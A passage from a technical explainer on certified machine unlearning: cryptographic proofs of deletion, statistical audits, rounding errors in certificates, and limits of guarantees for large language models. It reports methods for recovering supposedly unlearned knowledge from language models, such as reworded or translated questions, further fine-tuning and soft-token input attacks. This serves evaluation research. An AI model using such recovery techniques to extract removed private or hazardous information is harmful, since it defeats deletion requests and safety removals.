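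One proposed defense chooses the batches with verifiable random functions, whose outputs look random and come with a proof that the provider did not pick them. It also flags retained records whose gradients are very similar to a deleted record's, because a near-duplicate can preserve the deleted record's influence whichever batches are drawn. But by the retraining standard, a genuine duplicate isn't a forgery, since a model retrained without the deleted record would still learn from the duplicate.

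When a certified method relies on noise, the provider must also prove that it drew the noise from the right distribution. It must do so without revealing the noise, because anyone who knew the noise could subtract it.

Proving full retraining takes an enormous amount of computation. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a much simpler update, an approach outlined earlier in *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (Maheri and Davidson, 2025). Here the company does the checking instead of its users. It distributes a model, phones adapt it to their owners' data, and the company later wants proof that every phone has removed certain training data. It sends each phone a list of weights to set to zero, chosen because they matter most for the data to be removed. The phone zeroes them and adjusts other weights to recover accuracy on its owner's data. The proof shows that the phone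 carried out both steps as specified, without revealing its model.

Generating a proof for an image transformer took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes. Maheri and colleagues report that this is more than ten million times faster than verification based on retraining, which would take over 2,000 years at that ratio. The adjusted image model recovered about 99% of its accuracy on personal data, and a small language model trained on code recovered about 70%.

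The proof takes less computation because it shows only that the phone applied the prescribed update, not that the update removes the influence of F. Maheri and colleagues test for removal in experiments, using a retrained model for comparison. That model is not part of the proof, which provides no ε.

Even a proof of full retraining covers only the committed data and the committed model. The provider may have kept the old model, or a copy of the records on another server. Wang and colleagues accept that nothing can stop a provider with direct access to the data from secretly sharing it, but assume the provider won't because the data gives it a competitive advantage. A provider that trained on a record without committing to it can also truthfully prove that the committed dataset doesn't contain that record. Users must also be able to check that the answers they receive come from the committed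 model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume they can, since otherwise checking the retraining would be pointless.

### Auditing an algorithm by guessing

A cryptographic proof can show that an algorithm ran, and a statistical audit can test whether that algorithm removes the influence of deleted data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside several groups of records. In each run, they pick half the groups at random, train a model on those groups and the retain set, then unlearn the groups. The auditor sees only the unlearned model and guesses which groups were used in training.

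With six groups, there are 20 ways to pick three. A model retrained on R has seen none of the six, so a guess based on it names the right three only one time in 20. If the unlearning algorithm has a certificate, the auditor's success rate is therefore at most

e^ε/20 + δ

If she is right in 60% of a very large number of runs and δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 12, so ε is at least about 2.5. With fewer runs, she has to allow for luck, which reduces this lower bound on ε.

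Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead compare two unlearned models, which can be up to 2ε apart. For six groups and δ = 0, the success rate is at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19), so a 60% success rate implies ε ≥ 1.7.

The main test used a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For methods without a certificate, each group was a single image, and the auditor guessed on the 3,000 of 4,500 images she was surest about. The table gives the smallest ε consistent with her guesses at 95% confidence.

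| Method | Forget set drawn at random | Forget set mostly from separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning, certified | About 0 | About 0 |
| Fine-tuning on R | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent on F, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Training on R with an ascent step on F after every step | 101 | 0 |
| The same, with an ascent step after every four steps | 96 | 66 |
| Hessian-based Newton step | 142.5 | 10 |

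A certificate has to hold for every forget set, so the higher number in each row is the one that counts.

The auditor can't identify every deleted image, even with an ε of at least 80. By the paper's formula, getting about 66% of the 3,000 guesses right is enough for that figure, and about 71% is enough for 142.5. A small advantage on each image adds up over thousands of images, as it did in the attack on SISA. The leak about any one image may be modest, but no certificate with a small ε and δ = 0 can cover the deletion of all 2,250 images together.

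The Newton step is the method of Zhang, Dong and colleagues. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the method's poor result to the network's nonconvex loss, because they believe its certificate requires a convex loss. The published bound does cover nonconvex losses, but the earlier measurements show that it is far too loose to give a neural network a small ε.

### Why a low score proves little

An audit can refute a guarantee but can't prove one, because a low score may only mean that the attack was weak. For example, gradient ascent scored 0.17 on a language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, which looks excellent, but it scored about 80 on CIFAR-100.

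The near-zero scores for noisy fine-tuning also need careful interpretation, because they held even where the certified ε was 100,000. Either the proof is extremely pessimistic or the audit missed a great deal. For the certified methods, the auditor had only six groups of 750 images. According to the paper, ten perfect runs with six groups would show an ε of 4.00, but this appears to be the lower bound on 2ε, which makes ε at least 2. Even if all 100 runs in the test had been perfect, the formula would have given only about 3.2, so the audit couldn't have distinguished an ε of 5 from one of 100,000.

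Group size also exaggerates the contrast between certified and uncertified methods. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent with nine groups of 500 images, its score fell to at most 1.3. But there is some evidence that the noise itself helps. They also audited noisy fine-tuning with too little noise for a certificate, judging each group separately. After one unlearning step, the score was 0.11 with groups of 750 images and 0.007 with groups of 100.

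Rewind-to-Delete also scored low, but its certificate holds only if every training step uses the full dataset. Trained this way, the network reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it had learned little that would need deleting.

For simple convex losses, the gap between the audited and the certified ε is smaller. In one test, the audited ε was 0.39 for a certified ε of 1, 2.5 for 10, and 4.4 for 20. In another, it was only 2.3 for a certified ε of 100. Some gap is normal, because a proof covers the worst dataset and the best possible attack, while an audit tries one dataset and one attack. The number of trials also limits the ε that this kind of audit can show. With 200,000 test models, the limit is about 10.2, even if every guess is right.

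An outsider who distrusts the provider would still need its code or cooperation to run an audit, because every run includes training and unlearning. The six-group design takes 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible choices, then 100 test runs. Even if the algorithm passes, the provider may not have used it when Alice asked for deletion.

### Scoring methods against retraining

Tu and colleagues compare unlearning methods using their guessing game, in which an adversary tries to tell deleted records from unused test records. A method's score is 1 minus the advantage of the best attack, where the advantage is the attack's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. Averaging over every split of the data would take too long, so they use one split and then swap its forget and test sets. The swap also cancels the bias from records that happen to look like training data. Two unrelated splits would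 not cancel this bias, and an attack could appear to succeed perfectly against retraining.

On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993 and Selective Synaptic Dampening scored 0.888. A model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587, and retraining only the last layer scored 0.576. Tu and colleagues attribute the high score for doing nothing partly to weak attacks, which evaluate one record at a time. The scores are more useful for ranking methods than for deciding whether a method is good enough.

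The paper also uses a certificate to derive a limit on the advantage. With δ = 0, this limit is 92% at ε = 1, and it rules nothing out from ε = 1.1 upwards. The earlier limit on guessing which of two forget sets a model was originally trained on is tighter, allowing 81.6% accuracy at ε = 1, or an advantage of 63%.

An auditor with a single model has no retrained models to compare it with, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable". The paper replaces the comparison with a statistical independence condition and proves that this condition and a limit on lost usefulness together imply approximate unlearning. Independence is easier to test, but a finite test can only detect dependence, not rule it out.

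### When rounding breaks the proof

Even an honest provider can fail to meet its proven guarantee, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a record with value 1 to a total of 16,777,216 leaves the total unchanged, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the provider later deletes that record by subtracting 1, the total becomes 16,777,215, which is 1 less than if the record had never been added.

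In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the model that the computer actually produced, before the provider releases it. In ridge regression, the retrained weights w_R satisfy Hw_R = B, where H is the curvature matrix and B is the sum of each retained input multiplied by its target. After many deletions, the stored versions of H and B may have drifted from the true ones, so even an exact solution to the stored equation would give the wrong weights.

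The check uses a matrix P that is approximately the inverse of H. Let ω be an upper limit on the size of I − PH, where I is the identity matrix, and ρ an upper limit on the length of P(B − Hw) for the computed weights w. If ω is below 1,

distance from w to w_R ≤ ρ/(1 − ω)

In the earlier one-weight ridge example, H and B are both 6 after deletion, so the retrained weight is 1. Suppose rounding, much exaggerated here, has left the stored H at 6.03. The provider computes the weight as 6/6.03 = 0.99502, which solves the stored equation exactly. With P = 1/6.03, ω is 0.00498 and ρ is 0.00495, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.00498 on the distance from the retrained weight, which is also the true error.

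After each deletion, the system tracks how far rounding could have moved the stored values and includes this in the limit, so it doesn't have to rebuild H from all the retained records. For other strongly convex losses, it divides the residual gradient by μ, as before, but allows for rounding in both the gradient and μ. A provider that uses noise can then add enough to hide the resulting distance.

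In a stress test, a check of the stored equation approved nearly all the models that should have failed, while the new check approved none. However, the version that tracks rounding initially approved only 4,838 of 7,293 acceptable models (66%), compared with 99.97% when the system rebuilt its evidence for each check.

Zhao and colleagues also applied their checks to four published methods without changing how those methods delete records.

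| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| Newton removal (Guo and colleagues) | The point at which the provider must retrain moved by up to four requests; in some cases the method had stopped earlier than necessary |
| Newton step with noise added to the weights (Zou and colleagues) | In 32-bit arithmetic, checking the final model directly gave a typical error limit 2.28 times tighter than adding up separate limits |
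| ScaleGUN, for graph data | All 15 certificates remained valid |
| CEU, for graph data | The models missed the chosen tolerance; the median error was 8.9%, and the median proven limit was 14.1% |

The number format used for a model's weights can by itself make a guarantee impossible. In a test with a linear classifier on top of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, bfloat16 was too coarse to represent any set of weights within the chosen tolerance. Another 16-bit format was precise enough because it keeps more digits.

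The check runs inside the provider's own system and relies on its records, so by itself it can't convince someone who thinks the provider is lying. A cryptographic proof can show a skeptic that the prescribed update ran, but not how much rounding error built up. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the two together.

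## Do these guarantees cover large language models?

A certificate covers the removal of training records' influence on a model, but people who ask for deletion from a large language model often want a change in behavior, such as the model no longer stating a fact or losing a dangerous ability. A provider can remove the records' influence without achieving that change, and vice versa.

Suppose a provider trains a language model on a newspaper article and a court record that both mention the town where Alice lives. The newspaper asks the provider to delete the article. Retraining without the article is exact unlearning, but the new model can still name the town because the court record mentions it too. If the provider instead trains the original model to decline questions about Alice, it no longer names the town. But its weights still depend on the article, and someone who can read its probabilities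 may notice that they are unusually high for the article's exact sentences. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) describes a method that even uses the original model to draft every answer, then rejects drafts that resemble deleted material.

The two aims can also conflict. If retrained models name the town 90% of the time, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 requires the unlearned model to name it at least 88.9% of the time. A model that always declines to name it fails the certificate for every ε unless δ is at least 0.9.

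Tracing a fact to the records it came from is also hard. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fact can persist through related information. A model might infer Alice's town from her employer's address and a story about her short walk to work, even if no retained document names the town. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), notes that facts and abilities may come from records nobody can identify, so a forget set chosen for convenience may miss some of them. An AI assistant may also have saved the fact in its own notes after training, and changing the weights does not erase those notes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) calls such mismatches between methods and aims fundamental.

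### Certificates for parts of a model

The certificates that work with language models mostly cover a small part trained on top of a frozen network. Zhao and colleagues' linear classifier, for example, uses the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier's loss is strongly convex, so the bounds for approximate removal apply. The bounds cover only the records used to train the classifier. If one of those records was also in Llama's own training data, the record's influence on Llama's weights remains.

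Methods that fine-tune a model in separable modules, such as S³T, extend the guarantee to fine-tuning but not to pretraining. S³T's developers tested it on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. To cover pretraining too, a provider would have to train the whole language model in separate parts from the start, as SISA does with smaller models.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to dangerous knowledge. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The paper proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the provider can remove. Removing those experts may take away an ability, but it erases the influence of training records only if the router and the remaining experts never learned from them. If the provider moves the knowledge after ordinary training, the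 router and the remaining experts have probably already learned from those records.

### Certificates for whole models

Two surveys from 2026 describe certified unlearning for whole language models as unsolved. *Unlearning in LLMs* lists guarantees of forgetting and scaling to billions of parameters as open challenges, and *SoK* says that certified methods for nonconvex losses still face a barrier to practical use on large models. Noise is a large part of the problem. Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning needs no assumption about the loss, but the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. To hide a starting gap of 0.25 at ε = 50, the same settings that gave the small image transformer ViT-Tiny a noise vector of length 125 would give a 3-billion-parameter model one of about 2,900.

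A provider can avoid noise by repeating part of the training. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) does this with deterministic replay for language models with billions of parameters. The provider logs the order of the documents, the random seeds and the settings. To delete a document, it returns to a checkpoint saved before that document first appeared and repeats the later steps without it. If the hardware and software reproduce every number, the weights and optimiser state are exactly those the same run would have produced without the document.

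Replay works for any loss, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. If training uses each document once, in random order, the provider has to repeat, on average, half of the run to delete one document and 90% of it to delete nine, because replay has to start from the earliest deleted document.

*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) relies on differential privacy instead. A provider can train a model with differential privacy, save it, and fine-tune a copy on the same data without differential privacy to improve accuracy. When someone requests deletion, the provider discards that copy and fine-tunes a new copy of the saved model on the retain set. The new copy depends on the forget set only through the saved model, so the certificate has the same ε as the private training. That ε is for a forget set of one record, however, and it grows with the size of the set.

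*LMCleaner*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers certified unlearning during training. When the provider detects an unwanted text, the method removes the influence the text has had on later training steps, truncating the calculation to save time. Truncation is safe if a text's influence fades. But the influence grew in the earlier one-weight example, where four training steps with the deleted record were enough to change which minimum the model reached. A certificate based on truncation has to rule out such cases by assumption or hide the remaining error with noise.

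### Guarantees about average behaviour

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, bound the difference in predictions instead of the difference in weights. Their method uses two simple statistical models of the data, called proxies. One proxy, p̂, describes all the training data, and the other, p̂_R, describes only the retained data. The difference between their predictions estimates how deletion should change the network's predictions. If the original network gives label y the probability f(y|x) for input x, the corrected probability is proportional to

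f(y|x) · (p̂_R(y|x) / p̂(y|x))^a

where a sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into vehicles and animals, and the provider has to delete all the aeroplane photographs. For one of them, the network and p̂ both give "vehicle" a probability of 90%, while p̂_R gives it 60%. The corrected probability is 60% with a = 1 and 78.6% with a = 0.5.

The theorem compares the corrected predictions with an ideal, the true probabilities of the labels in the retained population. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the ideal probabilities and the model's. Averaged over all inputs,

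gap after correction = gap before + Z(a) + a · (gap of p̂_R − gap of p̂)

The provider can estimate Z(a) from data. Z(a) is zero at a = 0 and stays at or below zero up to a largest safe value of a, which the provider finds with a simple search. If p̂_R is also closer to the ideal than p̂ is, the last term is negative or zero, so the correction can't increase the average gap.

The provider can't fully check this condition. It can test the proxies on retained records that it set aside, but it doesn't know the ideal predictions on the forget set. If the test fails, the algorithm sets a to zero, which leaves the network unchanged. This still satisfies the theorem, which guarantees only that the gap doesn't grow. Dine and Furon also bound the remaining gap, but the bound depends on how well the proxies and the original network fit distributions that nobody knows exactly.

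The method was tested only on image classifiers. The table shows the aeroplane example on CIFAR-10, which uses a small classifier with about 100,000 trainable weights on top of a frozen image network, DINOv2-Small. The gaps here are measured from a retrained classifier.

| Classifier | Deleted aeroplanes labelled "vehicle" | Gap on deleted photos | Gap on test photos | Time, compared with retraining |
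|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 5.0 | 0.49 | – |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 100% |
| Proxy correction | 61.9% | 0.48 | 0.062 | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.7% | 2.7 | 0.27 | 7.7% |
| SCRUB | 4.1% | 29 | 2.6 | 7.7% |

The "Retrained" row shows the gaps between separate retraining runs. The proxy correction closed about 90% of the original gap on the deleted photographs and did much better than the older methods. Still, the remaining gap was about 50 times as large as the gap between two retrained classifiers.

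For a language model, x would be the text so far and y the next token, a word or piece of a word. Dine and Furon show that three existing unlearning methods for language models fit their formula, but they did not test the theorem's condition on any language model. The guarantee would also be weaker than it looks, because an average gap of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over an answer of 500 tokens. The average over all prompts can also be small even when the gap is large on a few of them, and Dine and Furon say that an average bound does not guarantee privacy for individual records.

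Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, argue that the assumptions behind provable methods often fail for generative models. Their method instead uses conformal prediction when the model answers a question. Conformal prediction calibrates a system on sample cases so that, say, 95% of new cases from the same population meet a chosen standard. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who picks unusual questions, because those questions aren't drawn from that population.

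### The Microsoft study

In November 2026, Microsoft Research reported in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* that a language model can seem to have forgotten something but still reveal it when asked differently. The full paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), used one 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers fine-tuned it on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, and then applied six unlearning methods.

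Two of the methods steer the model through its prompt without changing its weights. When the forget set grew to 20 authors, their scores on the standard test fell to 0.001 and 0.006 out of 1. The researchers therefore stress-tested only the four methods that fine-tune the model. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model to avoid the deleted answers, and RMU disrupts its internal representation of the deleted material. The stress test used 40 questions about two deleted authors.

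| Method | Score on the standard test | Recovery under changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The standard score compares the model's behaviour on the deleted questions with that of a model trained without them. SimNPO scored almost perfectly but lowered the recovery rate by less than 13 percentage points, so a high score is poor evidence that the information is hard to recover.

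The recovery rates are less certain. A second language model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 out of 1 as a recovery. A person checked ten responses and reached the same judgement on seven. In one disagreement, the scoring model counted a made-up answer as a leak, although the answer described a florist as an architect. In another, it missed a real leak.

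The study also gives no recovery rate for a model that never saw the authors, which would get some answers right by guessing. In the paper's main example, the unlearned model reveals that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. The recovery rate also depends on how the questions are worded and how leaks are measured. When the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses leaked, but they scored those responses by overlap with the correct answer instead of using the second model.

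Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify a related problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Some tests put so much new information into the model that it relearns the deleted facts. Running the same test on a model that was never trained on the deleted data would show how much of the recovered knowledge comes from the test itself.

### Do these results refute certified unlearning?

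None of the methods in the Microsoft study came with a certificate, so their failures don't contradict any proof. Dolgova and Stich explicitly use "certified" to mean closeness to a reference distribution, not success on a particular test. Still, a certificate does limit recovery, because it covers anything an attacker computes from the published model. If she has no other source of information about the forget set,

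recovery rate after unlearning ≤ e^ε · recovery rate after retraining + δ

Both rates are averages over many runs of training and deletion. Suppose a method with ε = 1 and a negligible δ had a recovery rate of 72.8%. This would contradict its certificate only if the recovery rate from retrained models on the same questions were below 26.8%. A study would have to measure both rates to test the certificate.

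The inequality also covers attackers who train the model further. Such training can restore much of the knowledge that uncertified unlearning methods seem to have removed. Under a certificate with a small ε, it could recover the knowledge only about as often as it would from a model that never saw the deleted records.

### A guarantee against recovery

A certificate limits recovery only relative to retraining. If the retrained model learned Alice's town from the court record, the certificate lets the unlearned model reveal it too. A provider that wants to promise that a fact is hard to recover at all has to choose a baseline that never saw the fact in any document, and prove something like this for every permitted adversary:

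recovery rate from the unlearned model ≤ recovery rate from the baseline + τ

where τ is a small allowance.

The guarantee means little unless it limits what the adversary can do. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines attacks that adjust the numbers a model receives as input instead of choosing words. These attacks can make a language model output any information, even information it never learned. An adversary this strong recovers the information from the baseline 100% of the time, so every model satisfies the inequality. A useful guarantee could limit the number and length of the adversary's questions and, if the adversary can change the weights, the amount of further training and the data used for it.

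Feng and colleagues propose a principle of minimal information injection for recovery tests, which would keep the test from supplying the answer. They also find it useful to define memorisation in terms of compression. Roughly, a model has memorised a text if a prompt shorter than the text can make it produce the text. If a 20-token prompt makes a model reproduce an unpredictable 200-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model, whereas with a 300-token prompt, the passage could have come from the prompt.

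The guarantee also has to define what counts as recovering a fact. A rule that counts only word-for-word answers would miss a correct paraphrase, while a loose one can count false answers as leaks, as the Microsoft study's automatic judge did. For facts with few possible answers, the guarantee must also account for how often the baseline is right by chance. If a question has two equally likely answers, a model with no information about the fact will be right half the time.

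*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives such a guarantee for image generators, bounding how often a removed concept reappears under a specified attack pipeline. Automatic classifiers detect the concept, and the bound accounts for sampling error and classifier mistakes. Suppose a classifier finds the concept in 2% of 10,000 attacked images and misses it in up to 3% of all images. A standard bound on sampling error adds about 1.2 points at 95% confidence, so the true rate is at most about 6.2%. This figure applies to that attack and to prompts from the same distribution, so a better attack could recover the concept more often without contradicting the theorem.

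### Leaving the data out before training

A provider that knows in advance which data it doesn't want can exclude them before training. For the excluded records, this gives the same guarantee as exact unlearning, with ε = δ = 0 and no assumption about the loss. The weights contain no trace of those records that later training could restore. Exclusion suits material that a provider can identify beforehand, such as instructions for making a particular weapon. It doesn't help Alice, who asks for deletion after the model is finished, unless the provider trains a new one.

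Filtering documents out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the knowledge in them. If 1,000 documents explain a dangerous procedure and the filter catches 99% of them, ten remain, and the model may learn the procedure from those. It may also piece the procedure together from harmless sources. A broader filter lowers this risk but also removes useful material, such as medical papers that discuss the chemicals involved. Neither filtering nor an unlearning certificate protects against someone who has the removed documents and can change the model's weights, because she can train the model on those documents.
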